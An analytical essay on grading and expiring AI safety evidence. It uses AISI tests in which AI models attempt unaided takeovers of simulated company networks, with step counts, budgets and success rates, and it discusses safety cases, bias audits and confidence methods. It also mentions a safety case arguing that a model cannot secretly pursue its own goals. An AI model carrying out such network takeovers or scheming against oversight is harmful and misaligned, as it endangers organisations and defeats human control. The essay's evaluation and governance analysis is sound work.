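The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, builds simulated company networks and has models try to take them over without human help. The first, called The Last Ones, is small and weakly defended, and taking it over requires 32 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, never got to the end. It completed 16 steps on average, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. A record of that result might look like this:

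| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Claude Opus 4.6 cannot take over a small, weakly defended company network unaided |
| Model version | Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026 |
| Test conditions | The Last Ones, 10 attempts of up to 100 million tokens each, no active defenders |
| Result | No full takeover, 16 of 32 steps on average |
| Test date | Early 2026 |
| Review date | 1 September 2026 |
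| Triggers for an earlier review | Another model completes the network, or someone finds a much better way of running this one |

The facts in the table come from AISI, but the review date and triggers are only illustrations. The interval of about six months follows the EU's Code of Practice.

A model's name may not identify which version was tested. According to AISI's April report, no model had completed The Last Ones before Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version with the same name completed it in 6 of 10. The newer version also completed a second network, Cooling Tower, which the earlier version had failed to complete. With so few attempts, the rise from 3 to 6 could be partly luck, but the Cooling Tower result also suggests that the newer version is more capable.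 Epoch AI attributes some of the disagreement over how Mythos Preview compared with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to people testing different versions.

The record should also include the budget, which AISI measures in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8 steps with 10 million tokens and 16 with 100 million. AISI's *More compute, more capability* notes that no model completed the network with a budget below 30 million. A tester who stopped at 10 million would have seen even Mythos Preview fail and might have concluded that it couldn't do the task.

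The effect is just as large on shorter hacking tasks. When AISI raised the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the length of task that the best models could reliably complete rose from about 2 hours of expert work to 14. If a score is still rising at the token limit, AISI treats it as a lower bound. Opus 4.6 was still improving at 100 million tokens, so the test supports only the claim that the model can't take over the network within that limit.

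The number of attempts matters too. A model that succeeds in one attempt out of ten on average would still have a fair chance of failing ten times in a row:

(1 − 0.1)¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

Ten failures alone rule out only success rates above about 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. To rule out rates above 5%, AISI would need 59 straight failures. The step counts are somewhat reassuring, because a model that gets halfway on average probably isn't close to finishing.

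### The small network from March to December

Suppose nobody repeats the Opus 4.6 test, and that an item whose review is overdue is deprecated for six months and then disallowed.

| Date | New information | Status for Opus 4.6 | Status for newer models |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | No model has completed the small network | Acceptable | Disallowed |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview completes it in 3 of 10 attempts | Acceptable, after a review | Disallowed |
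| 1 September 2026 | The review date passes | Deprecated | Disallowed |
| 1 December 2026 | AISI reports that two OpenAI models took over a hardened network in every completed run | Deprecated | Disallowed |
| 1 March 2027 | The review is six months overdue | Disallowed | Disallowed |

The last column is the same throughout because the Opus 4.6 result was never evidence about newer models. A developer could not have used it to support releasing Mythos Preview, even in March, when no model had yet beaten the network. Each new model needs its own test and record. A small, cheap model released in December might well fail to beat the network and get its own "acceptable" status.

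The April news should trigger a review for Opus 4.6, but probably not a downgrade. Mythos Preview's success makes the older model's failure slightly more informative. Before then, every model had failed, and a design mistake might have made the network impossible to take over, as with many of the problems in SWE-bench Verified. After April, AISI knew that a model could take it over within the budget Opus 4.6 had.

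The old result becomes less reliable as people find better ways to use the old model. By September, people may be able to afford longer runs and have better software for managing them. In tests by AISI and the security company Irregular, bigger budgets helped both older and newer models, but the older ones gained less. The result for Opus 4.6 therefore probably goes out of date more slowly than the news about newer models would suggest. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks the best models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. Much of that growth comes from new models, so the doubling time is a poor guide to when a result for an unchanged model needs a review.

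The December report isn't about Opus 4.6, so its publication doesn't change the status. The report does suggest that the small network is saturated for the strongest models, as AISI predicted in April when it said it would build networks with real defences.

### The hardened network

Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company doing sensitive research, is the most difficult network AISI has built so far. It has stronger security than The Last Ones and lacks the way in that AISI deliberately left there. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported the results for three OpenAI models.

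| Model | Completed runs that took over the network | Median cost | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | $429 | 42.6 hours |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | $168 | 15.4 hours |

The run counts come from Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), and the times come from Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). An unrelated fault stopped a twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra.

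The claim that a model can't take over such a network unaided is now false for both Astra models, at least under AISI's conditions. For GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, failure to take over the network is acceptable evidence for the claim within the budget AISI allowed. AISI warns that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts, so an early review date would make sense. If OpenAI had used Sol's failure to predict how GPT-6 Astra would do, the prediction would have been wrong in every completed run.

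AISI also published a list of the test's limitations. Most of them affect the two kinds of result in opposite ways.

| Test condition | GPT-5.6 Sol's failure as evidence that it can't do this | The Astra models' success as evidence of a real threat |
|---|---|---|
| The models' cyber safeguards were off | Stronger | Weaker |
| A setup error gave the models extra access at the start | Stronger | Weaker |
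| No security team was watching | Stronger | Weaker |
| The models had no internet access | Weaker | Stronger |
| The network was small and had no cloud systems | Unclear | Unclear |

The setup error shows why a reviewer has to work out which way a flaw pushes a result before changing its status. GPT-5.6 Sol failed despite the head start the error gave it, which makes its failure more convincing. An automatic downgrade for any flaw would count the error against every result, including this one. For the last row, Thesis9 points out that a small network has fewer ways in but is also easier to navigate.

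Repeating a test like this is cheap. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost, ten attempts would cost about $1,700, and the 59 needed to rule out a 5% success rate roughly $10,000. A developer could therefore replace an outdated result within weeks, unlike an agency that has to replace an old algorithm. Replacing the test itself takes longer. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, and the Astra models beat it the first time AISI used it, so developers may have no test left for their next model until someone builds a harder network.

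### Using the old result to explain an approval

Suppose a company decided in March 2026 to offer Opus 4.6 to its customers, partly because of the result on The Last Ones. In April 2027 a customer misuses the model, and an investigator asks whether the approval was reasonable. By then the result is disallowed for new decisions, but the investigator can still use it to assess the 2026 decision. The model had failed ten times with a large budget, and AISI had not yet seen any model succeed. Those facts would still explain the decision even if someone had since got Opus 4.6 to complete the network by running it for much longer.

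Whether an investigator can explain the result depends on which records survive. A single line reading "failed, 16 of 32 steps" wouldn't show whether the model was stuck or ran out of tokens. The investigator would need a report on how the testers tried to bring out the model's abilities, along with the transcripts of individual runs. Goemans and colleagues recommend writing such a report and giving it, with the transcripts, to an independent reviewer.

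The first version of Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower, a network that simulates an industrial control system. AISI found that the model had got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the failure was no evidence either way about its ability to attack industrial equipment. Reporting only the result could have led readers to conclude that the model was bad at this.

The company should also keep the description of the test it had at the time. AISI has published two estimates of how long The Last Ones would take a human expert, 14 hours in its paper and 20 hours in its report on Mythos Preview. An investigator who found only one estimate couldn't tell how hard the decision-makers thought the test was.

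After an incident, the company would have a motive to alter its files in its own favor. If it had timestamped the transcripts on the day of the approval, as an archive timestamps old signatures, the investigator could check that they hadn't changed since. If Anthropic has kept the model and AISI has kept the network, the investigator can also rerun the test with the original budget, an option nobody has with an old signature.

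### When a safety case rests on several items

A developer rarely relies on one test. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches an argument in which the developer lists several dangerous capabilities and provides evidence that the model has none of them. The conclusion needs every part, so its status can be no better than that of the weakest item:

status of the case = worst status among the items it needs

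This is NIST's minimum rule for signatures, and here too it gives only an upper limit. In a safety case the doubts add up. Suppose a case needs five items, each of which has a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others. The chance that all five are right is

0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77

If the probability that one item holds falls to 70%, the chance that all of them hold falls to about 57%, which is lower than for any single item. A case built from five deprecated items is therefore weaker than a case with only one, although both get the same status under the rule. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that each claim in their own template is treated as either true or false, and suggest assigning probabilities instead.

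If a developer has two separate arguments and either would be enough, the case instead has the status of the better one, as with a hybrid of two encryption algorithms. For example, the developer might argue that the model can't take over a network, and also that its safeguards would stop anyone from using it for that.

Two tests of the same ability don't provide this kind of backup. A model that fails one hacking test but passes another has the skill, so the failure no longer supports the claim that it doesn't. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a second set of results for two of the models AISI tested. On the hard tasks in one of its test suites, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 17% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 39%. Neither solved any of the most difficult ones. These results give some reason for caution about GPT-5.6 Sol despite its failure on Zero Energy, and they agree with AISI's results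 for GPT-6 Astra.

Suppose OpenAI had a safety case for each model, claiming that releasing the model would not help anyone take over a hardened network. The status listed for the safeguards tests in the table is an assumption.

| Evidence | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's hardened network | Acceptable | Disallowed |
| Irregular's tests | Deprecated | Disallowed |
| Tests of the safeguards | Acceptable | Acceptable |
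| **Case that needs all three** | Deprecated | Disallowed |
| **Case in which inability or safeguards would be enough** | Acceptable, with a deprecated backup | Acceptable, with no backup |

A case like the one in the last row has occurred. Before releasing GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI said that it could not rule out a "Critical" level of hacking ability, the highest in its framework, and that it had expanded its testing of safeguards. Thesis9 reports that OpenAI later rated the model Critical and released it with tighter safeguards and extra vetting for people who wanted broader access. OpenAI could no longer argue that the model was safe because it lacked the ability, so the safeguards had to be sufficient on their own. AISI's test could not help in judging them because AISI had run the models with the safeguards off.

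The backup is also worth less if the same mistake could undermine both arguments. Suppose each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If the errors are unrelated, both arguments are wrong 1% of the time. But if half of each 10% comes from a shared mistake, such as underestimating how long attackers will keep trying, the chance that both are wrong is

0.05 + 0.95 × (0.05/0.95)² ≈ 0.053

That is more than five times as high. A record should therefore list the assumptions behind each item, so a reviewer who finds that an assumption is false can look up every other item that depends on it.

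When one argument no longer holds, the other should also be reviewed, even if its evidence hasn't changed. While GPT-5.6 Sol was the strongest model OpenAI offered, someone who got past its safeguards would still have had a model that failed to take over the hardened network, whereas GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12. A test in which safeguards blocked 95% of harmful requests might have been adequate for GPT-5.6 Sol but far too weak for GPT-6.2 Astra.

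## Are grades better than valid or invalid?

With four statuses, a developer has to keep track of review dates, triggers and published reasons for using weakened results. A plain valid or invalid needs much less upkeep, so the grades are worth having only if the middle one prevents mistakes that a binary label would cause. The argument that it does goes like this:

1. Evidence usually weakens before it fails.
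2. Replacing it takes time.
3. Until a replacement exists, a binary label either keeps weak evidence in force or removes evidence that people still need.
4. A middle grade with an end date prevents both.

### Does evidence weaken before it fails?

Research on bias provides one of the few direct measurements of how AI evidence ages. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) had language models decide whether to invest in startups whose founders differed only in gender, origin and university. Facchini audited four models in September 2025 and returned a year later, when only one was still available under the same name. That model still favoured founders from elite universities, but the advantage had shrunk to about four fifths of its original size. The 2025 audit was therefore weaker evidence than before but not invalid, because it was still right about the direction of the bias though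 wrong about its size.

Facchini could no longer test the models from the other three audits, because the providers had retired two and withdrawn the third from the service Facchini used. The newer models from the same companies favoured the same founders, though by different amounts, so an old audit could still suggest what to look for.

A result's age alone is a poor guide to how much it has weakened. *Approved Too Late* (2026) examines software that adjusts itself while running and asks for approval before each change. The situation may change between the approval and the action. At the same delay, the share of verdicts that would have come out differently ranged from 5.3% to 48.4% across five test environments. Those delays are far shorter than the life of a safety test, but a ninefold spread at a single age suggests that one expiry period would not suit every result.

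Iacono (2026) reaches a similar view from 40 published studies in *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*. The newest model in each study was a median of 281 days old at publication. Iacono declines to estimate a general rate at which evidence goes out of date, because a ranking of models may be outdated by the next release, while a finding about students' trust in AI may last for years.

Some evidence fails suddenly, as confidence in Dual_EC_DRBG did. A four-status scheme can still handle such cases because it also allows an immediate ban, but the middle grade doesn't help with them. Nobody has counted how often AI safety evidence weakens gradually. Gradual weakening seems likely for tests of what a model can't do, because people get better at prompting a little at a time, and less likely for safeguards, where one published trick may defeat a filter for everyone on the same day.

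### How long does a replacement take?

An automated test is quick to repeat. Facchini ran another round of the investment audit five weeks after the second, and AISI could repeat its network tests for a few thousand dollars. If a developer can get a new result within a week, there is little reason to let anyone use the old one in the meantime.

Other evidence takes months to review. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a review of a single argument, that Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. Six people each spent about a day a week on it for three months. Updating an argument is also hard to automate. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists the obstacles, including large volumes of operational data and a lack of common standards for revising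 the argument when a model's behaviour changes.

The middle grade should therefore last as long as it takes to produce a replacement, perhaps a week for an automated benchmark and a few months for a study with human experts. Someone also has to be responsible for the replacement. In Iacono's collection, 35 of the 40 studies included a model family that already had a successor, but only three clearly reran their tests on a successor. Academics have little reason to go back to a finished paper, and a developer may not have much more reason to redo a result that is still officially valid.

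### Does a binary label force a bad choice?

A defender of the binary label could argue that it still allows time for a transition. A regulator can announce in January that a result will become invalid in June, which gives everyone time to replace it. The regulator can also declare the result invalid at once and grant exceptions to people who need it for longer.

An announcement and an exception would both work reasonably well. But with an announcement, people could still use the result for any purpose, including new ones, until June, whereas NIST restricted Triple DES years before banning it. An exception amounts to a middle grade for one developer. Others who rely on the same result may never hear about the exception or learn why the regulator thought the risk acceptable.

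The closest published scheme to a graded one for AI evidence is *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a method for approving AI systems such as an agent that issues refunds. Every exception needs a reason, a named approver and an expiry date, and it leaves the status of the evidence unchanged. A binary scheme with exceptions like these would be about as good as a graded one, as long as the regulator published the exceptions. The case for grades is then mostly that everyone can see and compare them.

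### A middle grade with a deadline

Srivastava's scheme also has something close to a middle grade. Each piece of evidence comes with a list of the components it depends on, such as the model, the prompts or the tools. When a component changes, the effect on the evidence depends on the size of the change and how much the evidence relied on that component.

| Size of the change | Evidence relies heavily on the component | Evidence relies on it somewhat | Evidence hardly relies on it |
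|---|---|---|---|
| Very small | Someone checks that the evidence still holds | Nothing happens | Nothing happens |
| Minor | Someone has to repeat the test | Someone checks that the evidence still holds | Nothing happens |
| Major | The evidence no longer counts | Someone has to repeat the test | Someone checks that the evidence still holds |

The middle grade requires someone to repeat the test before anyone uses the evidence for a new decision. The evidence can still support an existing approval until a stated deadline. This grade is stricter than NIST's "deprecated", which allows new signatures, and stricter than the version of "deprecated" set out earlier for AI evidence, which allows new releases if the developer publishes its reasons.

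For a high-stakes test, Srivastava's rule looks better. A developer that has to repeat a test before releasing a model loses some time, but one that has to switch off a model overnight may cut off hospitals and businesses that depend on it. However, a model in use can do harm every day, while an unreleased one mostly can't, so the deadline has to be short. Srivastava suggests that approvals for the most worrying systems last at most 90 days, and that no approval outlast the hard expiry date of any evidence it depends on.

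Srivastava acknowledges that, under the scheme, twenty very small changes could each leave a piece of evidence in place but together make it worthless. An organisation would therefore need its own limit on how many such changes it tolerates. Nobody has yet tested whether these rules lead to better decisions.

### Expiry dates and numbers

Two other schemes could be used instead of grades. A fixed expiry date is the simplest. Under a New York City law in force since July 2023, employers that use AI tools in hiring must commission an independent bias audit, and its result counts for up to a year. The audit then expires without anyone having to notice a problem. But the expiry date doesn't depend on whether the model has changed. The providers Facchini studied give between zero and six months' notice before changing or retiring a model, so an employer could spend most of the year relying on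 an audit of a model that no longer exists.

A number could carry more information than any label. Specialists in assurance cases, which include safety cases, have long tried to express confidence in an argument as a probability. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes one of the more developed methods. Assessors first check whether the argument is logically sound and whether every credible doubt that could change the decision has been answered, and they use probabilities to supplement that check.

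Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried the method on a small invented piece of a safety case about hacking. It had seven components, and multiplying their probabilities gave the confidence in the whole. To reach 95%, they needed about 99.3% for each:

0.9927⁷ ≈ 0.95

They doubted that anyone could be so sure about questions such as how quickly a company would detect a new kind of attack. Multiplying lower, made-up estimates gave a confidence of 20%, and a more cautious formula gave zero. The result depended so heavily on the formula that a manager deciding on a release would have learned little about the model from it.

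In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025), Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend either formula for general use. Both give very low figures for the final conclusion, largely regardless of how the parts of the argument relate. In their new method, the formula depends on that relationship. For instance, if each part covers a separate share of the problem, the method averages the parts' figures.

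An average can hide a weak part of an argument. Suppose an argument has 19 parts that experts trust at 95% and one that they trust at 10%. The average is about 91%, although one part is probably false. Graydon and Holloway, who criticize numerical methods, had raised examples of this kind. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that a reviewer would already have rejected the weak part as unsound before anyone calculated an average. That answers the example, but it also means their average is safe to use only after an argument has passed a binary check.

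In *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic*, Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025) avoid numbers because a probability doesn't show how much its author knew. They label each claim true, false or uncertain. If an essential claim is uncertain, so is the conclusion, and they say nobody should accept the argument. Practitioners seem to share some of their doubts about numbers. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 practitioners, of whom 13 viewed numerical methods negatively and one positively.

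*How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a simple count of how many known doubts reviewers have resolved, such as eight out of ten. The count is easy to check, but it leaves out how serious the other two doubts are.

| Scheme | Advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Valid or invalid | Anyone can apply it | Weak evidence is either fully usable or unusable |
| Fixed expiry date | Works even if nobody notices a problem | Ignores what happens before the date |
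| Numerical confidence | Helps compare arguments and find weak spots | Depends heavily on the formula and on guesses |
| Four grades | Separates new decisions from old ones and gives time for a replacement | Needs someone to judge the evidence and enforce the end date |

Numbers and grades can work together. Bloomfield and Rushby think numbers are most useful where systems pose different levels of risk, as with the five assurance levels for aircraft software, because the numbers help engineers decide where less effort is acceptable. NIST also combines the two, estimating an algorithm's strength in bits and then deciding what agencies may do with it. A number alone wouldn't be enough for that decision, just as a developer told that experts are 82% confident in a test still has to find out whether that is enough for a release.

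The four grades are less precise than a number, since "deprecated" could describe a result that experts trust at 85% or at 40%. The published reason for the grade can supply some of the missing detail.

### How often should someone review a result?

A simple model gives a feel for how much the review interval matters. It is only an illustration, because nobody has measured how fast AI safety evidence fails. Suppose a result is sound at first and fails at a constant rate of *r* times a year, and that people go on using it until a review *T* years later. The chance that it has failed by time *t* is 1 − e^(−rt). Adding this up over the interval gives the average time people spend relying on a failed result:

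∫₀ᵀ (1 − e^(−rt)) dt = T − (1 − e^(−rT))/r

With a review once a year, the answer is about 0.05 years for evidence that fails at a rate of 0.1 a year and 0.37 years for evidence that fails at a rate of 1. If someone reviews the more fragile evidence twice a year, the figure is about 0.11 years for each interval, or 0.21 for the year. In days, this comes to:

| Time between reviews | Days a year on failed evidence, *r* = 0.1 | Days a year on failed evidence, *r* = 1 |
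|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 18 | 134 |
| 6 months | 9 | 78 |
| 3 months | 5 | 42 |

The share of time at risk depends only on *r* × *T*, so to keep that share the same, evidence that fails ten times as often needs review ten times as often. Reviewers would have to check the fragile evidence about every five weeks to get its time at risk down to 18 days a year. Using the same interval for all evidence would waste effort on the sturdy items and leave the fragile ones unchecked for too long.

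The model also assumes that a review always finds the problem and that a replacement is ready the same day.

### Dates for slow decay, triggers for sudden failure

If evidence weakens at a steady rate, its whole schedule can be worked out in advance. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *The AI Evaluability Gap*, use a simple curve in which confidence in a decision falls from its starting value C₀ at a rate λ:

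C(t) = C₀ × e^(−λt)

Suppose confidence starts at 95% and λ is 0.1 a year, and that a result has to stay above 90% to be acceptable and above 80% to be deprecated. It then drops to each level after

ln(0.95/0.90)/0.1 ≈ 0.54 years and ln(0.95/0.80)/0.1 ≈ 1.72 years

The result would be acceptable for about six months and deprecated for the next fourteen, and a developer could publish the end dates of both periods on the day of the test. If decay were ten times as fast, the acceptable period would end about 20 days after the test and the deprecated period about 63 days after it.

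Srivastava and Sah add that real decay is often discontinuous and that they chose this curve only to show that evidence ages. If a new attack cuts confidence from 95% to 20% in an afternoon, the result is never in the middle range. A published date doesn't help in that case, and someone has to respond to the attack itself.

In the review model, the benefit of such a trigger depends on how many failures outsiders notice. Suppose they notice 80% of failures within a week, and people then stop using the result until the next review. For the fragile evidence, with one review a year, the time spent relying on a failed result falls from 134 days to about 30. Achieving the same without the trigger would require a review about every nine weeks. If outsiders notice only 10% of failures, the time falls only to about 121 days.

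Results that can fail without anyone noticing therefore need dates, even if they fail suddenly. In the model, a result that has survived for a year is no more likely to fail tomorrow than a new one. But the chance that a result has already failed unnoticed grows with time, reaching 63% after a year when *r* is 1.

Changes to AI models are often hidden from the people who rely on the tests. Facchini recommends linking new audits to changes in the model instead of a fixed interval, but notes that a model's responses may not reveal that its provider has changed it. In the two cases Facchini could check, providers had not kept to their promised notice periods. The recommendation therefore depends on two others: that providers be required to announce changes, and that every response identify the exact version. Until providers do both, it is safer for an employer to set a fixed date for the next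 audit.

Developers have better information, and they are trying to bring about some of the changes. The reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case pointed out that it relied on the company's models lacking certain abilities, and that the company was working to add some of those abilities because they also make a product more useful. The reviewers wanted the safety case to explain what behaviour would make it invalid.

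*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), which draws lessons from aviation, recommends that a governance document list the events that end its validity, set a time limit that applies even if none of them occurs, and name who must start the new assessment. The paper says no current AI governance document does all this. That seems a little too strong, since the EU's Code of Practice has versions of all three.

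### Grading without a security strength

NIST can explain many of its grades by security strength, measured in bits, but nobody can say how much less safe a model is once its hacking test is out of date, or how a weak hacking test compares with a weak biology test.

Other industries have standards that specify how much assurance a given level of risk requires. Barrett and colleagues note that none exists for the most advanced AI, so developers decide for themselves how much is enough. More testing can't fully make up for the missing standard. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that airliners must have fewer than about one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight, which would take around 115,000 years to confirm by testing a single system. Engineers can be confident that an aircraft meets this requirement because they also understand in detail how it works. AI developers understand their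 models much less well, so they have to rely more on tests.

Grades don't strictly require a common scale, though. NIST has disallowed algorithms for reasons unrelated to their strength in bits, such as a possible hidden key. Some AI claims also have a natural unit. In Srivastava's scheme, a developer measuring how often a safeguard fails must set the highest tolerable failure rate before testing, and the claim is supported only if the result rules out a higher rate. At 95% confidence, a limit of 10% requires 29 trials without a failure, and a limit of 0.1% requires 2,995.

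That works for one narrow claim at a time. Two competent reviewers could still disagree about whether a study with human experts is acceptable or deprecated, and no calculation would settle it. A grade for AI evidence is best understood as a rule about what people may do with the evidence, not as a measurement of safety.

### Would developers hide behind the middle grade?

People can come to treat "deprecated" as permission to carry on as before. No study has tested whether this would happen with AI evidence, but NIST has postponed some of its own bans, and a company with a popular product would have a strong motive to ask for more time.

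Whether the middle grade, "deprecated", makes developers more careful depends on the label the evidence would otherwise have had. It adds a warning and a deadline to evidence that people would have kept calling valid, but it gives developers extra months to use evidence that people would have called invalid. To reduce that danger, the evidence should become disallowed automatically at the end date, and an extension should require new evidence and approval from someone who doesn't profit from the delay.

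Developers may also grade their own evidence, and they can miss problems with it. For example, Google DeepMind's safety case argued that a model would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans to cause severe harm under ordinary oversight. Reviewers responded with two accidents that involved no stealth. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012, a software error cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes.

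Self-grading is a problem even when the only labels are "valid" and "invalid", and a middle grade could make it better or worse. A developer that would never declare its own test invalid might admit that the test is deprecated, but one that should declare its test invalid might choose "deprecated" because it sounds less serious.

Srivastava proposes recording how independent the assessors are, on a scale from the team that built the system to an outside party with no commercial interest in the result. Under this proposal, the builders' own assessment is not enough if the possible harm is severe or irreversible. Hafver and colleagues similarly count evidence from a source with a conflict of interest as strong only if another trusted party has verified it. However, developers often pay for outside review. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes graded levels of assurance for audits of AI companies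 and includes an appendix on the risks of having the audited company pay.

### A release is still yes or no

A company either releases a model or doesn't, however many grades the evidence has. Srivastava and Sah state this as a rule that an organisation takes an action only if its confidence in the decision exceeds a threshold it set in advance. The threshold is higher for actions that could do more harm.

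Because the threshold varies, the same evidence can support one action and not another. A deprecated hacking test might be enough for a developer to keep offering a model to a few vetted security companies, but not to offer it to the public. Srivastava's scheme allows for this, since one of its five possible outcomes is to restrict a system to certain users or tasks. But a restriction has to address the danger itself. Limiting a risky model to 1% of users reduces the scale of the harm but doesn't stop it from reaching those users.

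So there are more options than the objection accounts for, but it's correct that each one ends in a yes or no. Someone has to decide in advance which grades are good enough for which actions. If every grade except "disallowed" turns out to be good enough for every release, the developer's scheme is still binary, because the differences among the other grades never affect a release decision.

### When a binary rule is better

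A middle grade is useful only if there is time to act on it. A developer can't withdraw published weights, so the evidence for publishing them should either meet the full standard at the time of publication or not count. The same rule should apply to evidence about harms that nobody is willing to accept, whatever the benefit. In Srivastava's scheme, an organisation with an absolute prohibition may not fully deploy a system if the evidence that the system complies with the prohibition is missing or inconclusive.

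A middle grade also adds little when evidence is easy to replace or has plainly failed. If a model was found unable to do a task and later does it, calling the old result "deprecated" would only confuse people.

The last case is a user who can't judge the risk. The GAO's audit found that many large federal agencies lacked the expertise and records to judge the risk for their own cryptography. A small firm that screens job applicants with a model rented from a provider is in an even weaker position, because it can't see inside the model or tell when the provider changes it. Asking this firm to examine the risk of relying on a deprecated audit would achieve little. A usable rule would be that the audit counts until a set date or until the provider announces a change, whichever comes first, after which the firm needs a new one.
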